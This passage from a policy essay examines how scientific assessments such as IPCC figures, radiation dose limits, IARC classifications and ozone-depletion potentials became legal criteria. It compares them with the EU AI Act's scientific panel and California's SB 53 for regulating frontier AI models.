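The safety margin is probably the most useful of these for a regulator. Suppose a panel found that outside teams, given more time, typically get 20 more hacking tasks out of a model than its developer did. Company A's margin of ten tasks would then look too small. With a margin of 20, its model's score of 55 would count as 75 and cross the tier threshold of 70. The panel's finding would change the result even if the panel recommended no limit, because Company A had already set one. So far the panels' reports describe the gap between tests and real use but give no such figure.

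### The EU's scientific panel and the Commission's powers

The EU also has an expert body with a formal role in enforcement, the AI Act's Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission, its 60 independent experts advise on which models to classify as posing systemic risk and on how to evaluate them. Unlike the international panels, it can start a legal process about a particular model by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert".

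The panel may issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51, as the European Commission's *Article 90* summarises. At least a simple majority of members must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes and could pass with 29 members opposed. A company contesting an alert would know what majority the rules required, which the UN panel's "broad consensus" does not specify.

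The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it, and it can close the case without taking any measures. Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) sets out these rules. The experts can therefore make the regulator look at a model, but they cannot take it off the market.

A general finding is also hard to turn into an alert, because an alert about a concrete risk requires evidence about a particular model. The scientific panel could use an international assessment to explain why a test result is worrying, but it would still need the test result. The panel's advice on evaluation methods may eventually matter more than its alerts. If it recommended one way to run and score the hacking test, Companies A and B would at least be measuring the same thing.

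The Commission has had powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These include requesting information, obtaining access to models and recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the Code are still subject to these powers, because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Companies that have not signed can show compliance in other ways.

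Suppose the Commission obtains access to Company A's model and its own testers solve 72 of the 100 tasks with it. The model has then reached the tier that Company A itself set at 70, and the company will struggle to defend the release. If the testers instead get 55, as the company did, the Commission would have to argue that a tier starting at 70 is too lenient. It could reject a poor justification, such as one that ignores how much damage a model with a score of 65 could do. But to show that the right figure is 60, it would need evidence about how scores relate to harm and a view on how much harm is tolerable. The panels have supplied little of that evidence, and their mandates keep them from judging how much harm is tolerable.

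Better criteria may eventually come from standards bodies. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described the Code as a possible bridge until the EU adopts a harmonised standard, a technical standard that companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law. The final chapter allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions. A standard could specify the 100 hacking tasks and how to score them. If it also specified the pass mark, the standards body would have to settle the question that the Code left to providers.

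### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in 2025, uses a similar division of labour. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". An international assessment might influence the standards, but "industry consensus" again means agreement among companies.

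The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer can use these figures to identify which incidents to consider, but not to determine how unlikely they must be. One developer might tolerate a yearly probability of one in 1,000 and another only one in a million.

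A developer that violates its own published framework can face a civil penalty. Someone checking compliance would therefore compare the developer's conduct with its promises, much as the AI Office can compare Company A's score with its tier. The penalty gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

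## IPCC results that became legal criteria, and those that did not

Rules for frontier AI have so far taken at most a list of risks from consensus assessments. Climate law is about thirty years older and has taken much more from the IPCC, even though IPCC reports are not allowed to recommend policy. Governments have made the IPCC's methods for counting emissions compulsory and written its conversion factors into treaty targets, and Dutch judges turned a range from one of its reports into a limit on national emissions. But the IPCC declined to say how much climate change is "dangerous", and governments took 18 years to agree on an answer.

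### Counting a country's emissions

A country that promises to cut its emissions has to be able to count them. Nobody can put a meter on every car and boiler, so officials estimate emissions from things they can count, such as fuel sales. The basic formula is

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data measure the amount of an activity, and the emission factor is the amount of greenhouse gas released per unit of that activity. The IPCC's default factor for natural gas is 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule of energy in the fuel. With this factor, a country that burns 100,000 terajoules of natural gas a year reports 5.61 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

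The IPCC's guidelines offer three levels of method for burning fuel, called tiers.

- Tier 1 multiplies national fuel statistics by the IPCC's default factors.
- Tier 2 uses factors specific to the country. If laboratory tests show that the country's gas releases 55.5 tonnes per terajoule, the total falls to 5.55 million tonnes.
- Tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements at individual plants.

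Better tiers cost more, so the energy volume of the guidelines (IPCC, 2006) includes a decision tree for choosing between them. It also provides a simpler "Reference Approach", which a country can use to check its main estimate independently or to make a first estimate if it has few resources. In the terms used for AI, the guidelines provide an agreed method, because two offices with the same fuel statistics would get the same Tier 1 result.

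A permanent group maintains the inventory method. The IPCC's *Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (2018) describes a technical support unit in Hayama, Japan, and an online database of emission factors for countries whose circumstances do not fit the default factors. Users have to check for themselves that a factor suits their case.

In 2002 the scientific advisory body of the UN climate convention, meeting in New Delhi, invited the IPCC to revise its 1996 guidelines by early 2006. The IPCC describes the revised guidelines as the culmination of three years of work. Gómez, Watterson and colleagues (2006) wrote the chapter *Stationary Combustion*, which covers fuel burned in fixed equipment such as power stations. They came from eight countries, including Malawi, Sudan and Zambia, and from the International Energy Agency.

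The IPCC's guidelines became compulsory only when the countries that had joined the climate treaties decided to require them. In 2018 these countries agreed that everyone reporting under the Paris Agreement must follow the 2006 guidelines. The IPCC published a refinement in 2019, but countries may choose whether to use it because they have not agreed to require it.

None of this limits how much a country may emit. Governments negotiated those limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. It required 37 states and the EU to cut emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012, according to an International Court of Justice (ICJ) advisory opinion published by the United Nations in 2025. The Protocol and the IPCC's methods together came close to a complete criterion.

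| Part | Kyoto Protocol, 2008–2012 | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A country's emissions of six greenhouse gases or groups of gases | Governments |
| Test procedure | A yearly inventory by IPCC methods, which outside experts review | The IPCC, with governments' agreement |
| Limit | A target for each country, such as 8% below 1990 for the EU's members at the time | Governments |
| Confidence required | No fixed level, but reviewers could adjust doubtful estimates | Governments |
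| Consequence of failing | The country makes up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period | Governments |

The penalty for missing a target proved to be the weak part. Canada's inventories, compiled using agreed methods, made it obvious that the country was far above its target, but Canada left the Protocol before anyone could apply the penalty.

### Global warming potentials

Countries emit several greenhouse gases, so a single target needs an exchange rate between them. The global warming potential (GWP) of a gas compares the heat that one kilogram of it traps over a chosen period with the heat that one kilogram of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. If F(t) is the extra heating t years after the release, and H is the period in years, then

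GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ F_gas(t) dt / ∫₀ᴴ F_CO₂(t) dt

Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide while it lasts, but its effect fades with a lifetime of about 12 years, while some carbon dioxide stays in the air for many centuries. Methane therefore counts for less when the two gases are compared over a longer period. The IPCC's 2013 report put methane's global warming potential (GWP) at 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100 years.

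The 100-year value has changed as scientists revised their estimates of the effects of both gases.

| IPCC report | Methane's 100-year GWP | 1,000 tonnes of methane as carbon dioxide | Where treaty rules use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 21 | 21,000 tonnes | Kyoto targets for 2008–2012 |
| 2007 | 25 | 25,000 tonnes | Kyoto targets for 2013–2020 |
| 2013 | 28 | 28,000 tonnes | Reporting under the Paris Agreement |

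The IPCC's 2001 report gave methane a 100-year global warming potential of 23, but no Kyoto target was based on that figure. The 2013 report gave two figures, 28 and 34, so governments had to specify which one they meant. The higher figure included additional feedbacks in the climate system.

The value chosen for methane's GWP can decide whether a country meets its emissions target. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane in 1990, and has since cut these to 80 million and 1.3 million. Its target is a 25% cut. With a GWP of 21, its total falls from 142 to 107.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a cut of 24.4%, and it misses the target. With a GWP of 25, the same emissions give a cut of exactly 25%, and with 28 they give 25.4%, so the country meets the target in both cases.

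The Kyoto Protocol applied a revised GWP only to targets that governments adopted after the revision, so a country knew how reviewers would calculate its result before it accepted the target. A regulator of AI agents would need a similar rule because testers will keep finding better attacks. Without one, a developer could fail a test that did not exist when it designed the product.

Governments chose the 100-year period when they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, and the IPCC calculated the conversion values. The IPCC's 2013 report found no scientific argument for preferring 100 years to other periods. It called the choice a value judgement because it depends on how much weight people give to effects at different times. Over 20 years, the same 1,000 tonnes of methane would count as 84,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would greatly increase the emissions attributed to cattle farming and leaky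 gas pipelines.

An official who wanted a single score for an email agent's total harm would face the same difficulty. Researchers could estimate how many medical records and seating plans the agent leaks, but someone would have to decide how many leaked seating plans are as bad as one leaked medical record.

### *Urgenda v. the Netherlands*

A treaty already provided for the use of the inventory guidelines and the GWPs, but not for the 25–40% range that became law in the Netherlands. The range comes from the IPCC's 2007 report, which compared ways to keep greenhouse gases at or below 450 parts per million, a level that would give a good chance of limiting warming to 2°C. Under that scenario, developed countries as a group would have to cut emissions to 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020 and 80–95% below by 2050.

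The range is what would be necessary if governments wanted to stay below 450 parts per million, not a recommendation that they do so. It also depends on how rich and poor countries divide the work, which is partly a question of fairness. The IPCC printed the range in a chapter and a technical summary, but not in the Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line.

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the state to make it cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40%, or at least 25%, by the end of 2020. It won in 2015 and again on appeal in 2018. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order for a 25% cut.

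1. The European Convention on Human Rights protects life and private and family life. A state that knows of a real and immediate risk to these must take suitable measures, and climate change is such a risk.
2. The Netherlands must do "its part", even though its emissions are a small share of the world's. Otherwise every country could excuse itself by pointing to the others.
3. Deciding how large that part is belongs in principle to politics. But judges can identify a minimum where science and the international community clearly agree on one, and agreements that are not legally binding can be evidence of this.
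4. Governments had repeatedly endorsed the 25–40% range. They referred to it at the climate conference in Bali in 2007, urged developed countries to meet it in Cancún in 2010, and kept returning to it until the Paris conference of 2015.
5. The Dutch government had itself aimed for 30% until 2011. It then lowered its target to 20%, as part of an EU-wide goal, without explaining why this was still responsible.
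6. The government keeps its discretion above the minimum, so the order goes no further than 25%, the bottom of the range. The government also chooses how to get there.

The court agreed with the state that the range was not legally binding. It held that the duty came from human rights law, and that the range, together with the support it had gained from governments, showed how much the duty required. This was its answer to the objection that the judges had treated a scientific finding as a legal requirement.

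A critic could object that governments endorsed the range in non-binding decisions because they did not want to be bound by it. The court acknowledges that countries had political reasons for leaving these agreements non-binding. It therefore says that judges must show restraint and may set such a minimum only in clear-cut cases. This only partly solves the problem, because judges also decide which cases are clear-cut.

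The state also objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group, so one country might do less. The court replied that the Netherlands had among the highest emissions per person and had not explained why it should do less than the group. The state also argued that the IPCC's next report, in 2013–2014, had superseded the range. That report set no new figures for 2020, and 87% of its scenarios for reaching the same goal assumed that people would later remove carbon dioxide from the air. The court considered it irresponsible to rely on removal technology that did not exist on a sufficient scale.

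The state's best argument was that it could cut emissions faster after 2020 and reach the same result. The court did not rule this out, but found that the state had not shown which measures it would take or why they would be enough, and that delay would make the task riskier and more expensive. The state's own target for 2030, extended back along a straight line, implied a cut of 28% by 2020. A government with a credible plan might have been able to defend a lower figure, so the order depended on the state's poor explanation as well as on the IPCC's range.

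Inventory methods also affected the forecast cut in emissions. At the time of the appeal, forecasters expected a cut of 23% by 2020, with a margin of 19–27%. Their earlier forecast had been much lower, and most of the improvement came from a new calculation method that raised the estimate of emissions in 1990, the baseline year. According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, the government met the 25% target by the end of 2020, but emissions rose again after the Covid-19 lockdowns and the cut fell below 25% in later years.

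A panel on AI could make a similar conditional statement without exceeding its mandate. It could give the highest leak rate that email agents can have if society wants to keep leaks below a certain number a year. If governments then endorsed that figure year after year, a court might eventually ask a developer with a higher leak rate why it had ignored it. The panels have not yet published such a figure, so governments have had none to endorse.

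### The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion

The ICJ gave its advisory opinion in July 2025, after the UN General Assembly asked what international law requires states to do about climate change. Such opinions are not binding, but governments and national courts take them seriously. The judges consulted scientists unusually closely in preparation. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reports that they met privately in November 2024 with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other climate scientists.

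The judges relied mainly on IPCC reports for the facts. The states and organisations taking part agreed that these reports were the best available science, so nobody had to prove that greenhouse gases cause warming.

The findings also affected how much the law requires of states. Under international law, states must act with due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm, which means doing what they reasonably can with the means they have. The ICJ held that this duty becomes more demanding as harm becomes more likely and more serious, and that new scientific knowledge can make it more demanding still. States must also look for the relevant science, so a government with the means to do so cannot avoid the duty by not reading IPCC reports.

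The ICJ gave 1.5°C more weight than the wording of the Paris Agreement might suggest. The treaty aims to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The ICJ called 1.5°C the "scientifically based consensus target" and considered it the parties' primary goal, mainly because governments had adopted decisions in 2021 and 2023 that put 1.5°C first. It treated these decisions as agreements on how to interpret the treaty. As in the Dutch case, the number gained its legal weight from how governments used the science.

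The ICJ did not calculate a limit for any country. Each country's climate plan must reflect its "highest possible ambition", which depends on its responsibilities and means. A reader can learn from the opinion what to consider when deciding whether a particular country should cut its emissions by 40% or 50%, but would still have to work out the figure.

### "Dangerous interference"

The 1992 climate convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Officials can do little with that word alone, because two metres of sea-level rise would be a disaster for a low-lying island but a manageable expense for a mountainous country, and people disagree about how much risk to accept on behalf of their grandchildren.

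The IPCC left governments to decide what counts as "dangerous" climate change. In 2001 it described such decisions as value judgements that societies make through political processes, with science providing evidence. It instead grouped the main "reasons for concern", such as extreme weather and the loss of unique ecosystems, and showed how each grows with temperature, so readers could see which risks they would be accepting at 1°C, 2°C or 3°C of warming.

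Governments first agreed on a numerical temperature goal in Cancún in 2010, citing the IPCC's 2007 report. The goal was to stay below 2°C, and they also promised to consider 1.5°C. After adding 1.5°C to the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC for a special report on it. *Global Warming of 1.5°C* concluded in 2018 that this much warming was "not considered 'safe'" for most nations. The IPCC does not usually come this close to judging what is safe, but governments had already chosen the figure. The ICJ describes the Paris goals as an important "concretization" of the convention's objective.

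The IPCC was less prescriptive than accounts of this history can suggest. According to the Dutch Supreme Court, the 2007 report assumed that 2°C was probably the limit above which there was a risk of dangerous climate change. The court also accepted that the temperature limits depend on estimates, and that dangerous change could come at lower temperatures if, for instance, ice melted faster than expected. The 2°C limit reflects how much risk governments were prepared to accept, and the climate may not change abruptly just above it.

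The temperature goal also needed a test procedure and a level of confidence. The Paris Agreement does not specify how many years to average the temperature over. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than pre-industrial times, but scientists did not conclude that the world had missed the goal, because they understand it as a long-term average, typically over 20 years. Without that convention, a single hot or cool year could change whether the goal counted as met.

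Governments used the IPCC's vocabulary to express confidence. At the Durban conference in 2011, they compared their pledges with emission paths that had a "likely chance" of keeping warming below 2°C or 1.5°C. A path that only just counts as "likely" on the IPCC's scale has about a one in three chance of missing the goal, a much weaker standard than the 95% in the email agent example. Governments may have thought a stricter standard would be too expensive.

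### Reversals in the United States

A scientific finding can support a rule for years and then lose its legal effect without any change in the science. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate pollutants from new vehicles if it judges that they contribute to air pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. In 2009 the EPA made this "endangerment finding" for greenhouse gases, relying heavily on assessments by the IPCC and two US bodies.

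Opponents argued that the EPA had handed its judgement to outsiders. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2012 because an agency may base its own decision on existing reviews of the evidence. The EPA's finding then supported limits on vehicle emissions for more than a decade. Like the Dutch ruling, it turned general scientific findings into legal duties, although the statute had already specified the question the EPA had to answer from the science.

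In February 2026 the EPA revoked the finding and the vehicle standards that depended on it. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act did not authorize it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. A stronger IPCC report could not have rebutted this, because the argument concerned the meaning of a statute.

The US government also withdrew from the scientific process. In February 2025 it kept federal officials away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China. That April it missed the deadline for its yearly emissions inventory. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to leave both the IPCC and the climate convention. US scientists had helped to write the inventory guidelines and the assessments that their government was rejecting.

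Despite these decisions, other countries still have to use the 2006 guidelines, and the Paris reporting rules still count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The agency that made the endangerment finding could also revoke it, whereas changing the inventory rules would take agreement among nearly 200 parties. A rule for AI agents that a single regulator adopted would be as exposed to a change of government as the endangerment finding was.

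### Conditions that held where criteria emerged

In the cases where an IPCC result became a legal criterion, people had agreed on a quantity to measure, someone had asked for the result, and a body had the authority to adopt it.

| Result | Agreed quantity | Who asked | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory guidelines | Tonnes of each gas | The climate convention's scientific body | Parties to the climate treaties |
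| GWPs | Tonnes of carbon dioxide with the same effect | Governments that wanted one target for several gases | Parties to the climate treaties |
| 25–40% range | Percentage cut from 1990 levels | Governments commissioned the assessment, but not a target | Climate conferences, without binding force, then Dutch courts |
| Temperature goals | Average warming since pre-industrial times | Governments, for the 2018 report on 1.5°C | Climate conferences and the Paris Agreement |

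Government approval of the wording seems to have mattered less than its reputation suggests. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that the IPCC's Summary has a "perceived binding force". But the 25–40% range was not in the Summary and still became the basis of a court order, because governments endorsed it afterwards. The AI panels' findings could therefore become law even though governments do not approve them line by line.

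A bigger obstacle is that researchers have no unit for the danger of an AI model comparable to a tonne of methane, which is the same in every country. Bommasani says scientific consensus is lacking on which evaluations to use and how to design thresholds. Data on how people use a model could be a better guide to risk than training compute, but they are harder to obtain. He suggests that researchers could try to agree on which tests are valid and what they cost, and leave policymakers to decide how much burden on companies is acceptable.

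A common unit may already be possible for narrower properties. For example, if two laboratories agreed on the attacks and the scoring, they could both measure the share of attacks in which an email agent leaks a file. The EU's AI Office could ask its scientific panel for such a method, much as the climate convention's scientific body asked the IPCC for inventory guidelines. The Commission would then have to make the method compulsory and decide how many leaks to allow.

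## Radiation, carcinogens and ozone: three routes from assessment to rule

The IPCC leaves the choice of limits to governments and courts, but in some older fields experts have a larger part in that choice. In radiation protection, a private commission of scientists recommends dose limits, and most countries adopt them. California requires cancer warnings for chemicals that an international agency has classified as carcinogens. The ozone treaty's expert panels advise on whether farmers may keep using a banned pesticide.

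### How radiation limits come about

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly set up in 1955, assesses how much radiation people receive and how it affects them. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a registered charity, draws on UNSCEAR's assessments and other research to recommend limits, which UNSCEAR does not do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its partner organisations turn the ICRP's recommendations into safety standards, and each country then writes its own law. Nobody has to follow the ICRP's advice, but the ICRP says in its 2007 recommendations that virtually all national regulations and international standards on radiation protection are based on it.

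The sievert measures radiation dose, adjusted for how much harm different types of radiation do to different organs. Most people receive 2 or 3 millisieverts (mSv, or thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources.

To set a limit, the ICRP first needs to estimate how much risk a sievert adds. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Researchers had tracked deaths among them for 47 years by the time of the 2007 recommendations. The survivors received their doses all at once, while workers typically receive small doses over many years. The ICRP assumes that slow, low doses do half as much harm per sievert, and calls this factor of 2 a "broad whole number judgement". A US National Academies committee chose 1.5 instead, which would raise the estimated cancer risk by about a third. Experts therefore have to use judgement to estimate the risk, before anyone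 decides how much risk is tolerable.

With the factor of 2, the risk comes to 4.2% per sievert for adult workers and 5.7% for the whole population, which includes children. Both figures weight cancers by how deadly and disabling they are, and include a small allowance for inherited disease. The added risk from a year's exposure is then

added risk = dose × risk per sievert

| Who | Yearly limit | Risk per sievert | Added risk from one year at the limit |
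|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, ICRP | 20 mSv, averaged over five years | 4.2% | 0.084%, or about 1 in 1,200 |
| Workers, United States | 50 mSv | 4.2% | 0.21%, or about 1 in 480 |
| Members of the public | 1 mSv | 5.7% | 0.0057%, or about 1 in 17,500 |

The cancer may appear decades later, so these are additions to lifetime risk. They are also population averages, and a particular person's risk depends on age and sex.

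Neither the formula nor the survivors' data can show which of these risks is too high. The Health Physics Society's *What is the basis for the ICRP limit for a member of the public* explains how the ICRP decided. The ICRP took several doses that a worker might receive over a career and estimated the probability of a fatal cancer and the years of life lost for each. It judged about 1 sievert, which carries a lifetime risk of 4.2%, to be tolerable, meaning just short of unacceptable. Spread over 50 years, this dose comes to 20 mSv a year. Half the dose would carry a lifetime risk of 2.1%.

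The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used a different comparison when it last overhauled its rules in 1991. It set the limit so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in other industries. The ICRP was then lowering its recommended limit from 50 to 20 mSv, but the NRC kept 50, citing its regulatory experience. In 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to begin work on a lower limit. The two bodies' worker limits therefore differ by a factor of 2.5, although both bodies accept the linear model.

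### The dispute over low doses

The calculation assumes that risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. Specialists call this the linear no-threshold model, and it is very hard to test. Suppose researchers compare an exposed group with an unexposed group of the same size. The NRC cites an estimate that about 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers in any case. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra proportion δ of cancer deaths at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

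n ≈ 2.5 / δ²

people. At the ICRP's rounded figure of 5% fatal cancers per sievert, a dose of 1 sievert gives δ = 0.05, and 1,000 people per group are enough. At 100 mSv the researchers need 100,000, and at 10 mSv they need ten million. They would also have to make sure that the two groups did not differ slightly in how much they smoked.

The ICRP accepts that evidence to settle the debate over the linear no-threshold model is "unlikely to be forthcoming", but defends the model as a prudent basis for protection. A 2005 report by two French academies argued that radiation causes no cancer below a practical threshold. In 2015 petitioners went further and told the NRC that low doses are good for people. They asked it to raise the workers' limit to 100 mSv a year and apply the same limit to the public, a hundred times the current public limit. The NRC refused in 2021 because none of the authoritative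 scientific bodies supported basing regulation on the claimed benefit.

If no dose is safe, staying below the limit still leaves some risk. The ICRP therefore adds a second requirement, that doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). A plant whose workers receive 10 mSv a year complies with the limit but not with ALARA if it could cheaply reduce the dose to 2 mSv.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA. The order criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. In July 2026 the NRC proposed new rules that would keep the model and the basic dose limits but replace ALARA with specific protective measures, which would become compulsory as doses approach the limit.

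The order had also told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, which would allow a "go/no-go" check of whether doses are below a fixed value. The agency concluded that the evidence does not support such limits for cancer. One analysis it cites found that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of what a US worker may receive in a year. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) suggests that keeping the model also makes the rule easier to defend in court, because the agency reached the same conclusion in 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since. The scientific consensus seems to have limited what the agency could do, even under a presidential order.

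The argument against ALARA is that nobody can tell when they have done enough. In WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares it to telling drivers on a road with a 55-mile-per-hour limit that they must also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. The NRC expects its proposal to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is modest for a country with over 90 reactors, but Nieh says clearer requirements will also help companies design new ones.

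Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that companies would lose an incentive to keep doses low. If a worker's yearly dose rose from 2 to 10 mSv, the added risk would rise from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 2,400 without anyone breaking the rules. The industry replies, in WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026), that it will keep reducing doses, and the NRC adds that work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive anyway. The NRC would also let some workers exceed the yearly limit if their total over several years stayed low enough, and would allow case-by-case exceptions to the public limit. The comment period ended on 31 August, and the rule could take effect early in 2027.

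ALARA might have had a clear end point if the NRC had told companies to stop reducing doses once the cost exceeded the dollar value it already publishes for each unit of dose prevented. The NRC says companies' own benchmarks are generally much higher. A regulator could set a similar end point for the email agent by requiring a leak rate below 1% and any further safeguard that costs less than €50 per leak prevented. A filter that cost €20,000 a year and stopped 1,000 leaks would be compulsory, but one that cost €200,000 and stopped as many would not.

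### Hazard, risk and Proposition 65

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, answers a narrower question than the ICRP. It assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer at all, rather than risk, the probability that it will. Risk depends on how strong the effect is and how much exposure people have.

IARC convenes a group of scientists for each review. They grade the evidence from studies of people, animal experiments and research on biological mechanisms, then combine the grades into a classification.

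- Group 1: carcinogenic to humans
- Group 2A: probably carcinogenic
- Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic
- Group 3: not classifiable, usually because the evidence is inadequate

The groups rank the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, not how dangerous it is. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence is convincing for both. Smoking makes lung cancer around 15 to 30 times as likely, while eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%.

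These classifications have legal effect in California. Under Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, the state keeps a list of chemicals that cause cancer or harm reproduction, and businesses must warn people before exposing them to anything on it. Through a reference to the state's Labor Code, the law requires the list to include substances that IARC identifies as human or animal carcinogens. State officials do not repeat the scientific review. In 2018, a state appeals court rejected a claim by Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, that California had handed its power to a foreign body.

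IARC's classification puts a chemical on California's list, but the state decides how much of it a product may contain without a warning. A business doesn't have to warn if it can show that exposure poses "no significant risk", which California defines as at most one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. For glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, the state put the corresponding intake at 1,100 micrograms a day.

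California's level is far stricter than the radiation limit for the public. A person who received 1 mSv a year for 70 years would have an added risk of about 400 in 100,000. But exceeding California's level only requires a warning, while the radiation limit restricts what a plant may do. A strict limit is easier to accept when the consequences of exceeding it are mild. However, warnings on very many products give shoppers little idea which to avoid.

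### Glyphosate

In March 2015 IARC placed glyphosate in Group 2A. It found limited evidence of carcinogenicity in people, mainly a link with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma (a blood cancer), and sufficient evidence in animals. In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly found it "not likely to be carcinogenic".

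IARC and EFSA disagreed about glyphosate partly because they used different evidence and interpreted some of the same animal experiments differently. IARC relied on publicly available studies and considered commercial products that contain glyphosate, while EFSA also used unpublished company studies and concentrated on the pure substance. The disagreement is often attributed to IARC assessing hazard and regulators assessing risk, but that is only part of the explanation, because EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard.

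Later evidence has mostly supported the regulators. The US Agricultural Health Study followed about 54,000 people licensed to apply pesticides and in 2018 reported no overall link between glyphosate and lymphoma. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the EPA had not adequately supported its conclusion, and the agency withdrew the interim decision that contained it.

California listed glyphosate in 2017 because of IARC's classification. Courts blocked the resulting cancer warning, and in 2023 a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to print such a disputed claim violated their right to free speech. Private lawsuits were far more expensive. Reason's *Supreme Court Quashes Scientifically Bogus Lawsuits Against Roundup Herbicide* (2026), which is hostile to the plaintiffs, traces thousands of them to the 2015 classification. A law firm cited in Legal Newsline's *SCOTUS takes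 closer look at Roundup suits; Bayer encouraged* reports that by mid-2025 companies had settled nearly 100,000 cases for billions of dollars and about 67,000 remained.

In one of these cases, John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after using Roundup for two decades, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had not warned of the cancer risk. The US Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two on 25 June 2026. Federal law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones, as National Law Review's *SCOTUS* (2026) explains. The EPA had assessed the cancer risk and required no warning, so a state jury could not punish Monsanto for omitting one. Justice Jackson, dissenting, argued that a cancer warning would not have conflicted with federal law, according to KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri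 man in fight over Roundup* (2026).

The Court decided who controls the label and did not rule on whether glyphosate causes cancer. IARC had never said how much glyphosate was too much or recommended a warning. Its classification still became the basis for years of litigation, and companies paid billions of dollars while regulators kept approving the product.

### Ozone-depletion potentials

In 1987, countries adopted the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member state has since joined. The treaty requires its parties to have experts review the science, environmental effects, technology and economics at least every four years. Three panels do this work, one of them covering both technology and economics.

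The ozone-depletion potential (ODP) compares the harm that different chemicals do:

ODP = ozone lost per tonne of the chemical / ozone lost per tonne of CFC-11

CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of 1. The treaty gives CFC-115 and the pesticide methyl bromide an ODP of 0.6, and gives halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, an ODP of 10. Each country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's ODP and adds up the results within each group of chemicals. A country that uses 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-115 has a total of 130. If its limit is 65, it could give up all its CFC-115 and cut CFC-11 to 65 tonnes, or make a different combination of cuts.

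ODPs put different substances on a common scale, as global warming potentials do in climate treaties, and in both cases the treaty values can lag behind the science. Later assessments put the ODP of halon-1301 at about 15 or higher, but the treaty still uses 10. This made little difference once countries had to stop producing it altogether, because the weighting doesn't affect a limit of zero.

The limits have changed much faster. The original treaty required a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence of damage grew, the parties agreed to phase them out completely by 2000 and then, for developed countries, by 1996. The parties can tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. These changes bind every party without further ratification.

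### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, but the treaty allows exemptions for "critical" uses. In 1997 the parties set the criteria. A use qualifies only if

- losing methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption
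- the users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment
- the users have taken all feasible steps to minimise use and emissions
- existing stocks cannot meet the need
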